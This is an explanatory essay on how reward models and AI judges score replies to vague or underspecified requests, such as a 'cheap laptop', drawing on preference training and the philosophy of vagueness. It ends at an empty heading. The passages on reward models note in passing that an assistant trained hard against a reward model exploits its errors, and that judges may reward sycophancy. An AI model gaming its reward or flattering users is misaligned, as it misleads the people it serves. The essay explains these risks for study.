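# How reward models should judge responses to underspecified requests

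## What is an underspecified request, and who judges the answers?

An underspecified request leaves out something that affects which reply is best. People often make such requests, asking for a "short" summary, a "good" school, or a "cheap" hotel near the station. A human listener seldom has trouble with them, because the listener knows the speaker, can see the situation, or just asks. An AI assistant often has only the typed words and still has to reply.

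How an AI assistant replies depends a good deal on its training. Developers collect judgements about which of two replies is better, from paid people (annotators) or from other AI systems, and train the assistant to give the kind of reply that is judged better. They usually do this by fitting a reward model to those judgements and using it to score new replies. When a request is underspecified, the judge has to decide what the person wanted before comparing the replies, usually without ever having met them.

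### One request, several gaps

Suppose parents send the request "Recommend a cheap laptop for my daughter" without giving a price limit. Of these parents, 60% want a laptop for school work and mean cheap among all laptops. The other 40% have a daughter who edits video, and they mean cheap among laptops fit for video editing. A $350 laptop suits the first group but is useless to the second. A $900 laptop may be a bargain for video editing, but the first group would think it ignored their request for something cheap. (The percentages and prices are invented.) A reading is one way of filling in what a request leaves open, so this request has two main readings.

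Strictly, a request is ambiguous only if it has two or more distinct meanings. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "What is a transformer?", where the asker may mean a piece of electrical equipment or a type of neural network. The laptop request is hardly ambiguous in this sense. "Cheap" can also mean shoddy, but school parents and video parents all mean low in price. They differ over the comparison class, the set of things against which something counts as cheap.

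Even when the comparison class is fixed, the request doesn't give a threshold, the price below which a laptop counts as cheap. The parent could supply one by typing "under $500". Without it, the assistant has to interpret "cheap", which is vague. The word has no sharp boundary, so some prices are neither clearly cheap nor clearly not. If $350 is cheap for a laptop, then so is $355, and English has no rule about where to stop.

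The request also doesn't say what the daughter will do with the machine. This last gap has little to do with language. The parent knows the answer and could state it in three words, which would settle the comparison class but not the budget. So this missing fact accounts for the large disagreement between the readings, and the missing threshold accounts for a smaller one within each reading.

Researchers define these terms differently. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, use "underspecified" to cover four types of request: those with a missing component ("what's the capital?"), an undetermined word or reference (which "Giants"?), an undetermined perspective (did the First World War break out politically or militarily?), or an undetermined standard or preference (the best smartwatches of 2023). The laptop request is another example of the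 fourth type. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) uses the word more narrowly. In that paper, an ambiguous request leaves unclear which problem the user means, while an underspecified one poses a clear problem but omits facts needed to solve it. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, make a similar distinction for AI agents that carry out long office and coding tasks, and count "Book a reasonable flight" with no budget as underspecified.

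The narrow usage classifies the laptop request poorly, because the request lacks a fact about the case and therefore also supports two interpretations. The wide usage suits the study of reward models better, since the judge faces the same difficulty under either label.

### What the assistant can reply

A guess is a reply that assumes one reading of the request without saying so. Here, a guess might recommend a $350 machine, praise the battery, and never mention video. That serves 60% of the parents well, but the rest may not discover the problem until their daughter tries to edit her first film.

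An answer with a stated assumption recommends the same machine and adds a sentence: "I've assumed she needs it for school work; tell me if it's for something heavier." This short addition lets the parent correct an error that would otherwise be hidden.

An Overton response answers several reasonable readings of a request at once, for example by recommending a $350 model for school work and a $900 model for editing video. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that a public finds acceptable. Every parent gets a usable recommendation but also has to read those that don't apply, which is tolerable with two readings but much less so with twelve.

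With a clarifying question, such as "What will she use it for?", the model asks for the missing information before answering. The parent then has to reply before getting a laptop recommendation. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) treats both the clarifying question and the Overton response as viable ways to handle an underspecified prompt, and notes that developers instruct many systems to avoid answering only one interpretation.

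### How a reply gets its score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two replies to one request and a label for the better one. The best-documented early case is OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had annotators rank four to nine replies to each prompt. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. Their reward-model data covered about 33,000 prompts.

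The label is relative. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen reply need not be correct, only better than the alternative shown. If both replies to the laptop request are guesses, one is still chosen, and the data don't show that a question might have been better than either.

To turn such choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Each reply has a score r, and the gap between two scores fixes how often a judge should prefer one reply to the other:

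P(A preferred to B) = logistic(rA − rB) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

When two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reply that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has about an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every reply's score would not change them. A score therefore indicates only that a reply tends to be preferred over certain other replies to the same request, not that it is good in itself.

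The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. For each pair, training computes the loss −log logistic(r_chosen − r_rejected) and adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. If the model already scores the chosen reply 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13 and the model changes little. If it scores the rejected reply 2 points higher, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction is large. After training on enough pairs, the model can score replies that no annotator has read.

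A reinforcement learning algorithm then uses those scores to train the assistant, making high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Ouyang and colleagues did this with 31,000 prompts and subtracted a penalty when the assistant's wording drifted far from how it wrote before this training. They added the penalty because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and an assistant trained hard enough against it will exploit its errors. Training can also turn a small, consistent bias in the scores into a habit. If confident recommendations score slightly above "What will she use it for?" across thousands of prompts, the assistant will learn to recommend rather than ask.

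Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches a similar place with less machinery. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it as a way to train on preferences without reinforcement learning. It rests on a piece of algebra. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the trained assistant gives reply y to request x, π_ref(y|x) for the same probability before training, and β for the strength of the drift penalty. For the assistant that best satisfies a reward model under that penalty, the reward equals

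r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) depends on the request alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two replies to the same request, so the Z terms cancel. What remains is

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β log [π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β log [π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)])

and every quantity in it comes from the assistant itself, before and after training. Developers can fit the assistant directly to the preference pairs with the same loss as before. With β at 0.1, for example, doubling the probability of A and halving that of B moves the modelled preference from 50% to about 53%. The assistant's own probabilities play the part of the score, which is why Lambert insists that DPO is still learning a reward model. For underspecified requests this matters more than the saving in machinery, because DPO learns from the same labels and inherits whatever the labellers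 assumed.

The labeller is increasingly an AI judge, a language model prompted to compare or score replies. Developers give it judging instructions, the request and two replies, and it returns a verdict. They use these verdicts as preference labels, test scores for finished assistants, and direct rewards in training. For training rewards, the judge checks a reply against a rubric, a list of criteria that often covers just one prompt. Whoever writes the rubric for the laptop request has to decide whether to include "can edit video". AI judges are attractive because they are cheap. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of an AI label at under a cent.

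Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. Switching from human to AI labels could hurt on the laptop request, because an AI judge that assumes school work every time would give no hint of a second reading. Ten human annotators might split between the $350 and the $900 machine, which would hint at both readings.

### The annotator is usually not the user

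Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in their method: "our labelers are not the users who generated the prompts". A labeller could therefore misunderstand what the user meant. The labellers were roughly 40 contractors, who worked mainly on prompts written by OpenAI's customers. They were told to do their best to infer the user's intent and to skip inputs where the task was very unclear.

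The laptop request would pass that filter because nothing about it seems unclear. An annotator who assumes the laptop is for homework picks the $350 machine and never learns that the daughter edits video. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that preference labels are not ground truth in the way that mathematical labels are, because people make them under instructions and time pressure, and two reasonable annotators may disagree.

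Agreement between annotators doesn't prove that they are right either. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which the team considered quite high for such a complex task. But two annotators who both assume a request is about homework will agree perfectly, and both will be wrong about the 40% of parents who meant something else.

Sometimes the people who write requests also judge the replies. Annotators wrote some of the InstructGPT prompts themselves, and consumer products now sometimes show a user two replies and record which one the user picks. Having users judge their own requests could help, because they have a better idea than a stranger of what they meant. But they also have more reason to enjoy being agreed with. Lambert, crediting InstructGPT co-author John Schulman, warns that people who judge replies to their own prompts may reward sycophancy,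 that is, flattery and agreement.

### How common such requests are

Malaviya and colleagues drew 3,580 queries from five datasets that researchers use to test language models, including 2,500 from Chatbot Arena, a site where the public compares chatbots. They developed a set of query types by hand, then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label the queries, allowing more than one type per query.

| Label | Example | Share of queries |
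|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs? | 76% |
| Closed-ended | What is the capital of France? | 27% |
| Subjective | Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century? | 19% |
| Incomplete | What is the best team in the league? | 18% |
| Ambiguous | What is a transformer? | 2% |

The headline figure of 76% is easy to misuse. An "open-ended" query allows many detailed answers, and for many such queries any competent answer is good enough. Someone who asks how antibiotics work can get a decent explanation without first being asked a clarifying question, even though a nurse and a ten-year-old would want different explanations. The labels "subjective", "incomplete" and "ambiguous" come closer to identifying real problems. Because these labels overlap, the share of queries with at least one of them is somewhere between 19% and 39%. True ambiguity, the textbook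 case, is the rarest label.

The same team used three language models to label whether each query needed further context, and all three labeled 1,881 queries (53%) as needing it. That is more than the three troublesome labels can cover together, so the models must have flagged many queries that were merely open. The proposed context averaged more than nine follow-up questions per query. Someone shopping for a laptop is unlikely to answer that many, so counting what a request leaves open greatly overstates how often an assistant should ask.

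Automatic labels are also unreliable. Huang and colleagues tested ten open models on the simpler task of sorting questions into specified and underspecified, and the best was right 71% of the time on one set and 77% on a smaller, expert-checked one. That model marked between 16% and 53% of the questions in four question-answering benchmarks as underspecified. Errors at that rate could alone account for the 16%. It flagged one question, about the disease that killed the father of a composer born in 1811, on the grounds that historians dispute the cause of death. The person asking could not have filled that gap in the historical record.

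There is less evidence from people at work, but it is more direct. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, logged three junior researchers for two weeks as they used an AI system that searches the literature and writes reports. The team picked out 203 cases where a researcher reworded a query after seeing the answer. In 176 of them, the final version added information. Of these, 45% added limits of scope such as a period or population, 37% added precise technical terms, and 33% added preferences about the answer. The sample is tiny, and the selection favours queries that had gone badly. Still, in these cases the researchers supplied the missing details only after seeing an answer, and some may not have known what they had left out until then.

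## What does a vague word leave open?

The laptop request gives neither a comparison class nor a threshold for "cheap", and linguists have a formula that shows where each one fits. They call words such as "cheap", "tall" and "long" gradable adjectives, because things can be more or less cheap, tall or long. Degree semantics, a standard account of these words, treats each one as a function from things to points on a scale. "Tall" maps a person to a height, and "cheap" maps a laptop to a price.

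The bare adjective also needs a cut-off. The linguist Christopher Kennedy published a version of the account in 2007, and the philosopher MacFarlane, in *Vagueness as Indecision*, takes it as a starting point. In that version a thing is large if its size is at or above a threshold. "Cheap" runs down the scale instead of up:

x is cheap if and only if price(x) ≤ s(price_C)

Here price_C is the price function restricted to a comparison class C, and s is a function that takes price_C and returns a threshold in dollars. Context has to supply both C and s.

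Suppose C is all laptops and s returns $500. The $350 laptop is cheap, the $900 one isn't, and a $520 one is over the limit by $20. Now suppose C contains only laptops that can edit video, and s returns $1,000. The $900 laptop is now cheap, but the $350 one is neither cheap nor not cheap, because it isn't in C. This fairly explains why the $350 laptop is a poor recommendation for the video parents, since its price is fine but it can't edit video.

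Changing the class changes the standard. The teaching chapter *Fixing free parameters* gives the example of "expensive for a sweater" and "expensive for a laptop", which suggest very different prices. The noun after the adjective doesn't always name the class. In Kennedy's example, someone calls a car an expensive BMW but adds that it's the least expensive model BMW makes. The car is expensive compared with cars in general, but not with other BMWs. The video parents' "cheap laptop" works the same way.

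The comparison class doesn't settle the threshold either. MacFarlane imagines eleven apples of different sizes on a table. If someone asks for "the large one", the listener hands over the biggest, but if they ask for "the four large ones", the listener hands over the biggest four. Both requests are good English, and the apples are the same, but the threshold for "large" is lower in the second.

Some phrases supply their own threshold. *Pragmatic Reasoning and Semantic Convention* (Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues) gives the examples "two meters long", "longer than this knife" and "too long to fit in the rack". A parent could do the same with "cheaper than her old one". Comparatives need no threshold of their own, since x is cheaper than y whenever price(x) < price(y). This is why "cheaper" isn't vague even though "cheap" is.

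A vague word can also be useful without a definite threshold. In *Indeterminacy as Indecision*, a later set of lectures, MacFarlane (2020) describes a chemist who tells an assistant that "the tall test tube" contains acid. The assistant looks along a row of tubes and picks the tallest, because the phrase implies that only one counts as tall. If the chemist says instead that some of the tall test tubes contain acid, the assistant can't work out exactly which tubes the chemist means, yet still seems to understand. "Recommend a cheap laptop" is closer to the second remark. But if a parent choosing among three listed laptops asks about "the cheap one", a judge can tell that the parent means the cheapest.

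"Cheap" means more than "below the average price". Kennedy gives a reason in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, using the word "tall". Suppose two children, Kim and Lee, are 90 cm and 89.5 cm tall. If "tall" meant "above the average height", "Kim is tall compared to Lee" should be fine, because Kim is above the average of the pair. It sounds wrong, although "Kim is taller than Lee" is true. Likewise, nobody would call a $519 laptop cheap compared to a $520 one. In 2007, Kennedy required that the thing "stand out" on the scale. An AI judge that marked every laptop below the average price as cheap would have a clear rule, but the rule wouldn't match what "cheap" means.

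### Words with endpoints and words with several scales

Some gradable adjectives leave less open. Kennedy distinguishes relative adjectives, such as "tall" and "cheap", from absolute ones, such as "full" and "empty", whose scales have an end that can serve as the threshold. "Completely empty" and "slightly bent" sound natural, but "completely long" sounds odd, as does "slightly heavy" unless it means slightly too heavy. We can also infer that a pole isn't perfectly straight if another is straighter, but we can't infer whether either of two people is tall from knowing which is taller.

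People still use absolute adjectives loosely. Xiang and colleagues describe a theatre owner who complains that the house was "empty" when a few seats were taken. The owner could say that to the manager of a band that drew no crowd, but not to a detective who wants to know whether a murder suspect was in the audience. Similarly, a family that requests "an empty beach" will accept a few other people, but a film crew may not. The judge can start from zero people, since that satisfies everyone. A request for a "cheap" laptop has no such default except a price of zero.

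Words like "good", "healthy" and "talented" leave more open, because they combine several scales. Suppose a parent asks for a good school, and two schools have scores out of ten for exam results and ease of travel. Ashgrove has 9 and 4, and Birchwood has 5 and 9. With equal weights, Birchwood wins, 7 to 6.5. If exam results carry 60% of the weight, Ashgrove wins, 7 to 6.6. The parent hasn't given the weights or said which scales to include. Even once both are settled, someone has to decide how high a total makes a school good.

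Comparisons can fail too. Kennedy reports work by the linguist Timothy Grinsell, who connects such adjectives with a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow about voting. Arrow showed that no way of combining separate rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions and always give a consistent overall ranking. Three schools and three criteria are enough to see the trouble:

| Place | Exam results | Travel | Class size |
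|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ashgrove | Birchwood | Cedar Hill |
| Second | Birchwood | Cedar Hill | Ashgrove |
| Third | Cedar Hill | Ashgrove | Birchwood |

Someone who prefers whichever school wins on more criteria will put Ashgrove above Birchwood, Birchwood above Cedar Hill, and Cedar Hill above Ashgrove. Bradley-Terry scores can't represent this cycle, because they rank the schools in a single order. A reward model trained on equal amounts of all three comparisons would give the three schools the same score, as if the annotator had no preferences. Fixed weights on numerical scores would remove the cycle, but the parent hasn't supplied any.

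Grinsell traces vagueness itself to this kind of conflict between criteria. Kennedy objects that "tall" is vague even though it seems to depend on height alone. The same is true of "cheap" when it just means low in price.

### A dollar at a time

A $300 laptop is cheap if any laptop is. One dollar surely can't make the difference between cheap and not cheap, so a $301 laptop is cheap too, and so is a $302 one. After 2,700 steps of this kind, a $3,000 laptop is cheap. This is the sorites paradox, whose name comes from the Greek word for a heap. Laid out as an argument, it runs:

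1. A $300 laptop is cheap.
2. For any whole number n, if a laptop costing n dollars is cheap, so is one costing n + 1 dollars.
3. Therefore a $3,000 laptop is cheap.

The first line looks true, the last is false, and the reasoning is elementary, so we have to reject line 2. But in classical logic, anyone who calls line 2 false must accept that some exact price, perhaps $523, is the last cheap one. That seems absurd as well. Philosophers call a word tolerant if tiny differences never seem to affect whether it applies, and "cheap" seems tolerant. The same reasoning can lead a judge to accept an expensive recommendation, if the judge accepts each one because it costs barely more than the last acceptable one.

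Suppose the school parents could reasonably set the threshold for "cheap" anywhere from $400 to $600 (the range is invented). Then $350 is clearly cheap and $900 clearly isn't, but $520 is borderline. More facts about the laptop won't settle whether it is cheap. Xiang and colleagues make the point with a garden shop whose poles run from one metre to three in one-centimetre steps, all clearly labelled. Customers will call some poles long and others not long, and will be unwilling to say either about some in between.

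The main accounts of vagueness agree about the $350 and $900 laptops but differ on how to explain the $520 case. The philosophers who developed them weren't writing about reward models, so any implications for scoring a reply are inferences from their work.

### Crediting what holds on every threshold

*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning that speakers could fix in many ways. An admissible precisification makes a word completely precise while respecting its clear cases and its connections with other words. A vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. This view is called supervaluationism. Suppose the admissible precisifications of "cheap" for a laptop set the price threshold anywhere from $400 to $600. Then "the $350 laptop is cheap" is true, "the $900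 laptop is cheap" is false, and "the $520 laptop is cheap" is neither.

Fine rejects the simpler idea of giving borderline sentences a degree of truth between 0 and 1, because degrees don't capture the logical connections between sentences. If a blob of colour is on the border between pink and red, "it's pink" and "it's red" are both borderline, yet "it's pink and red" is plainly false.

The same problem arises with prices. "The $520 laptop is cheap" has degree 0.4, since 40% of the range lies above $520. "The $510 laptop is cheap" has degree 0.45, so its negation has degree 0.55. The usual rule gives "A and B" the lower of the two degrees, so "the $520 laptop is cheap and the $510 one isn't" gets 0.4. It should get zero, because any threshold that makes the $520 laptop cheap also makes the $510 one cheap.

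Supervaluationism has an odd consequence of its own. Line 2 of the sorites is false, because every precisification has a last cheap price. So "some exact price is the last cheap one" is true, although we can't truthfully name any particular price. Similarly, "the $520 laptop is cheap or it isn't" is true, although neither half is. Fine defends this with the ambiguous sentence "John went to the bank". If John went to a river bank and not to a money bank, "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on both meanings of "bank", although neither half is true on both. Fine grants that the result is counterintuitive but accepts it to keep the connections between sentences.

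It is harder to say which thresholds are admissible. If $400 is, it's difficult to see why $399 isn't. Fine accepts that "admissible" may itself be vague, but critics reply that his account still draws a sharp line, now around the clearly cheap laptops instead of the cheap ones. Fine has since proposed a different approach.

The 1975 view suggests that a reward model should credit a reply for what holds on every admissible threshold. Calling the $520 laptop cheap isn't false, but it doesn't earn credit for meeting the price condition. The reply "This one is $520, and there's a slower one at $390" does earn that credit, because both prices are correct wherever the threshold falls and the parent has at least one laptop that is cheap on every threshold.

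Asking "what is your limit?" would then be worthwhile only if the best recommendation changed somewhere between $400 and $600. If the $390 machine does everything the daughter needs, the parent's answer wouldn't change the recommendation.

### A sharp line that nobody can find

Epistemicists, whose best-known defender is Timothy Williamson, accept the conclusion that most people find absurd, that there is a last cheap price. They think people's use of the word "cheap" fixes that price, but nobody can know what it is. Even a correct guess wouldn't count as knowledge, since it could so easily have been wrong. On this view, borderline cases are cases of ignorance, so classical logic still holds and line 2 of the sorites is false. As MacFarlane presents their case, people resist it because they are "closet verificationists" who assume that if their words drew sharp lines, they would know where.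 But people accept that there is a current air pressure without knowing what it is.

Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, distinguishes two kinds of reluctance to answer a question. People are reluctant to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy because they don't know. They are also reluctant to say whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", but someone who knew all the relevant facts would be reluctant too.

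MacFarlane also worries that a threshold neither speaker nor hearer knows can't explain how they understand each other. The speaker is like someone who points at a mess of coloured pills, says "this one is red", and can't say which pill "this one" is.

Williamson's best reply is that rival theories also have sharp lines that nobody can find. A supervaluationist needs one between the last price that is truly cheap and the first that is neither truly cheap nor truly not cheap. Someone who believes in degrees of truth needs one where "this price is cheap" stops being fully true. If every theory has such a line, the theory with the simplest logic looks attractive.

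For an epistemicist judge, the claim that the $520 laptop is cheap is either right or wrong, and a sensible score would reflect the chance that it's right. If every threshold between $400 and $600 is equally likely, that chance is 40%. This equals the earlier degree of truth, but probabilities work better for combined claims. The chance that the $520 laptop is cheap and the $510 one isn't is zero, as it should be.

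Asking "what is your limit?" wouldn't reveal the hidden line between cheap and not cheap, because the parent doesn't know it either. It might reveal the family's budget, though, which is more useful. A parent with $450 to spend can't buy the $520 laptop, even if it counts as "cheap."

### Standards that follow the conversation

Another family of views has the standard vary with the conversation. In 1970 the philosopher David Lewis suggested treating the boundary of a vague word as one more setting that determines whether a sentence is true. One laptop is then cheaper than another if some setting makes the first cheap and the second not. Kennedy points out that, on this approach, a $519 laptop is cheaper than a $520 one only if some setting falls between them. Yet nobody comparing the two would call one "the cheap one" and the other "the expensive one", so that setting seems to be unavailable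 when people use the bare adjective. A defender of Lewis can answer that the meaning of "cheap" allows such a fine line, but something about how people use words in conversation stops them from drawing it. The defender would then need to explain what stops them.

Delia Graff Fara argued that to be tall is to have significantly more height than is typical. By the same reasoning, to be cheap is to cost significantly less than is typical. What counts as significant depends on somebody's interests. A single dollar hardly ever matters to anyone's purposes, so "cheap" seems tolerant, meaning that a cheap thing would still seem cheap if it cost a dollar more.

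MacFarlane objects that speakers don't have all this in mind. A parent who types "cheap" may not have decided whether "typical" means common or expected, or whose interests determine what is significant. A stranger couldn't guess the answers, and "significantly" is itself vague.

A defender could reply that people often understand a standard without being able to state it as a number. Anyone can understand "at least as tall as the Empire State Building" without knowing its height in metres. MacFarlane answers that the building exists and can be measured, while nothing comparable determines the threshold for "cheap".

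The linguist Chris Barker observed that if two people can both see how tall Feynman is and one says "Feynman is tall," the hearer learns something about the standard for "tall" but nothing about Feynman's height. Barker models this as reducing uncertainty about a standard that the conversation already has. MacFarlane admires the observation but rejects the model because he thinks that often no such standard exists yet.

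On Fara's view, a judge would have to score the $520 laptop against the parent's purposes. It might be cheap for a family replacing a lost $700 machine but not for one that has saved $450. The assistant could ask for the missing standard directly, with "What is your limit?" It could also ask about the interests behind that standard, with "What will she use it for?" The answer to the second question could both settle the comparison class and narrow the threshold, though it wouldn't reveal what the family can afford. Barker's observation suggests that if the parent can already see the price, an assistant that calls the laptop cheap is mostly telling the parent what to count as cheap, which it has no special authority to do.

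### No limit until someone sets one

Lewis also wrote in 1986 that "vagueness is semantic indecision", meaning that a vague word has many candidate boundaries and nobody has enforced a choice of one. MacFarlane takes the slogan literally, as a claim about people's plans.

His main example is a new worker in an apple-sorting plant. The apples travel along a belt marked with a millimetre grid, so the worker can already see how big each one is. When the supervisor picks up an apple 84 mm across and says "this is a large one", the worker learns nothing about its size. The supervisor is proposing a joint plan to count apples of that size and above as large, and the worker accepts it. They have not yet settled whether an 83 mm apple is large, and the supervisor may not have decided.

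In the formula, this means that s now comes from a plan rather than from the context. The speaker's state of mind usually fits many plans with different thresholds. Calling a $480 laptop cheap rules out plans with a threshold below $480, but it leaves open whether a $520 laptop is cheap, because some of the remaining plans count it as cheap and others don't.

Tolerance then has a practical explanation. A college admissions office starts with the obvious acceptances and rejections. It would be unwise to fix an exact cut-off score before reading the other files, because the best cut-off depends on how many strong applicants there are and where their scores cluster. People refuse to draw a sharp line for "cheap" for a similar reason, not because the word's meaning forbids one. The sorites is persuasive for the same reason, since a person who has agreed that $520 is cheap can seldom name a purpose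 for which $521 would be too much.

According to MacFarlane, a supervisor who declares an 84 mm apple large and an 83 mm apple medium doesn't seem to be using "large" in a technical sense. Counting ketchup as a vegetable for a school-lunch programme feels different, because it makes sense to add that ketchup isn't really a vegetable, but it would be strange to add that the 83 mm apple isn't really medium.

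The theory still needs an account of what it is to treat something as large or cheap. Williams (2016) examines that notion in *Vagueness as Indecision*, an essay with the same title as MacFarlane's, and connects uncertainty about borderline cases with the question of which plans are good. MacFarlane concedes a related gap. Plans normally specify what to do in particular circumstances, and he hasn't specified the circumstances. He suggests that thresholds could replace full plans without much damage to the rest of the theory.

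If MacFarlane is right, the parent may have no limit to report. "What is your limit?" would then ask the parent to set one, perhaps before they have any idea what $400 or $600 buys. Like the admissions officers, the parent might decide better after seeing some options. Wen and colleagues logged researchers who often added details to a query only after reading an answer. Those researchers may have been deciding what they wanted as they read, but the logs would look the same if they had simply forgotten to mention the details earlier.

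A reply that offers the $520 laptop as cheap would be a proposal, and a judge could reasonably ask how easy it is to turn down. "This one is $520. Is that cheap enough, or should I look under $400?" is easier to turn down than the recommendation alone. An annotator who marks down the bare recommendation as too expensive is deciding what counts as cheap for the parent, who may have no limit in mind. The reward model then learns that decision from the preference label as if it were the parent's own.

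## How can a listener work out the missing standard without asking?

A listener who can't ask still has the speaker's choice of word as evidence. Suppose a friend looks at a laptop in a shop window and says "it's cheap". The friend probably would have said nothing if the word fitted almost every laptop in the shop. So the remark is evidence about both the laptop's price and what the friend counts as cheap. In 2013 Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman published a model of how a listener could infer both at once. It is one of the rational speech act models, in which listeners reason about why a sensible speaker would make one remark rather than another.

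### Why the friend bothered to speak

*Fixing free parameters* sets the model out in three equations for the word "expensive", which are easy to turn round for "cheap". They start with a literal listener, an imaginary person who already knows the threshold θ and simply believes what they hear:

L0(x | cheap, θ) = P(x) / P(price ≤ θ) if x ≤ θ, and 0 otherwise

Here x is the laptop's price and P(x) is how common that price is. On hearing "cheap", the literal listener rules out every price above the threshold and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

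Next comes a speaker who knows the price and the threshold, and who chooses between saying "cheap" and staying silent:

S1(u | x, θ) ∝ exp(α × [ln L0(x | u, θ) − C(u)])

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so we still have to scale the chances of speaking and staying silent to add up to one. The speaker scores each option u by how confident it makes the literal listener of the true price, minus C(u), the effort of saying it, and prefers the option with the higher score. Silence takes no effort and leaves the listener's beliefs at P(x). The number α measures how reliably the speaker picks the better option, and when it is zero, the speaker is equally likely to speak or stay silent.

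Finally, the pragmatic listener, who stands for the real one, works backwards from the remark:

L1(x, θ | u) ∝ S1(u | x, θ) × P(x) × P(θ)

Lassiter and Goodman make P(θ) flat, so before hearing "cheap" the listener treats every threshold as equally likely.

Very low and very high thresholds are both poor guesses. If only the cheapest 1% of laptops counted as cheap, the friend would rarely be looking at a cheap one. If 99% did, the word would nearly always be true but would give the listener almost no information, so the friend would have little reason to say it.

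### Five laptops

In an invented market, 10% of laptops cost $350, 20% cost $500, 40% cost $700, 20% cost $900 and 10% cost $1,100. This example uses an α of 2 and a penalty of 1 for saying "cheap", the values that *Fixing free parameters* uses for a similar example about books.

F is the share of laptops priced at or below the threshold. The first two equations imply that a speaker who sees a qualifying laptop has a 1 / (1 + F²e²) chance of calling it cheap, where e² is about 7.39. With a $500 threshold, F is 0.3 and the chance is 60%. The friend sees a qualifying laptop 30% of the time, and so would say "it's cheap" 18% of the time (30% × 60%). Repeating this for each threshold and rescaling the results gives the last column.

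| Threshold | Laptops that qualify | Chance of saying "cheap" about one | Both together | Chance that this is the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $350 | 10% | 93% | 9.3% | 14% |
| $500 | 30% | 60% | 18.0% | 27% |
| $700 | 70% | 22% | 15.1% | 23% |
| $900 | 90% | 14% | 12.9% | 19% |
| $1,100 | 100% | 12% | 11.9% | 18% |

The listener learns a good deal about the price. The chance that the laptop costs $500 or less rises from 30% to 62%, and the expected price falls from $705 to about $554. The listener remains much less sure of the threshold. A $900 laptop still has a 37% chance of counting as cheap, even though 70% of laptops cost less.

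These figures depend heavily on α and the cost of speaking. If α is 4 instead of 2, the $500 threshold has a 52% probability and the $900 laptop's chance of counting as cheap drops to 11%. If α stays at 2 but the cost of speaking is zero, the most likely threshold is $1,100, at which every laptop counts as cheap. Xiang and colleagues point out that no theory fully predicts what the cost should be, so researchers usually estimate it from data.

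The model's thresholds also depend on the market. With α at 2 and the cost at 1, the most likely threshold is one that about 37% of laptops fall under. *Fixing free parameters* includes a more detailed distribution of laptop prices, with a median of about $900. On that distribution, the most likely threshold for "cheap" is about $725.

### Comparing the model with people

Xiang and colleagues tested the model on sets of five pictures, such as candles of different heights. They asked 97 people which picture in each set was "most likely", to estimate P(x). Another 116 people ticked the pictures that fit a sentence such as "It is tall", and 135 more guessed which object a speaker had seen and called tall. Across all 96 combinations of pictures and adjective, the model explained 78% of the variation in the guesses but only 60% of the variation in the judgements of what was tall, straight or bent.

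Most of the trouble came from absolute adjectives such as "straight". For relative adjectives, the model explained 82% of the variation in what people ticked and 69% in their guesses. "Cheap" is also a relative adjective, but the team didn't test any words about price.

The experiment also showed how hard it is to find out what a listener thinks is common. When the team asked people to rate every picture on a slider instead of choosing the most likely one, the estimates of P(x) were nearly flat. A listener who believed all heights were equally common would draw different conclusions from "tall".

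Qing and Franke's *Meaning and Use of Gradable Adjectives* instead treats thresholds as conventions, so the listener doesn't have to build one from nothing each time. Over time, a community settles on efficient thresholds, meaning those that give listeners the best average chance of identifying the right price, whether the speaker says "cheap" or stays silent. In the five-laptop market, a $500 threshold gives listeners a 38% chance. The $350 and $700 thresholds give 35%, and the $900 and $1,100 thresholds do worse.

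Speakers in this model mostly follow the efficient thresholds, with some errors. Qing and Franke fitted a parameter for how closely people follow them and got about 48. If we use that value here and leave out their other adjustments, the $500 threshold gets a probability of 64%, and a $900 laptop has about a 1% chance of counting as cheap, compared with 37% in Lassiter and Goodman's model. The 1% isn't reliable, because the value of 48 comes from judgements about pictures, but the example shows how much the two models can differ on the same market.

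In Qing and Franke's own experiment, 96 people looked at sets of 36 pictures and ticked the items they would call big, dark, tall or full. When a set had many large items, people ticked fewer of the small ones. Qing and Franke had taken most of their settings from an earlier experiment by other researchers, and their predictions explained 96% of the variation in the new answers. But they had to add an adjustment for each word, because people applied all four words more strictly than efficiency alone would suggest.

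Xiang and colleagues found that the two models predict guesses about objects almost equally well. For absolute adjectives, Qing and Franke's model is much better at predicting when people will accept "straight" but much worse at predicting when they will accept "bent". Neither result shows which model is better for "cheap".

### Warm for winter, cheap for a video laptop

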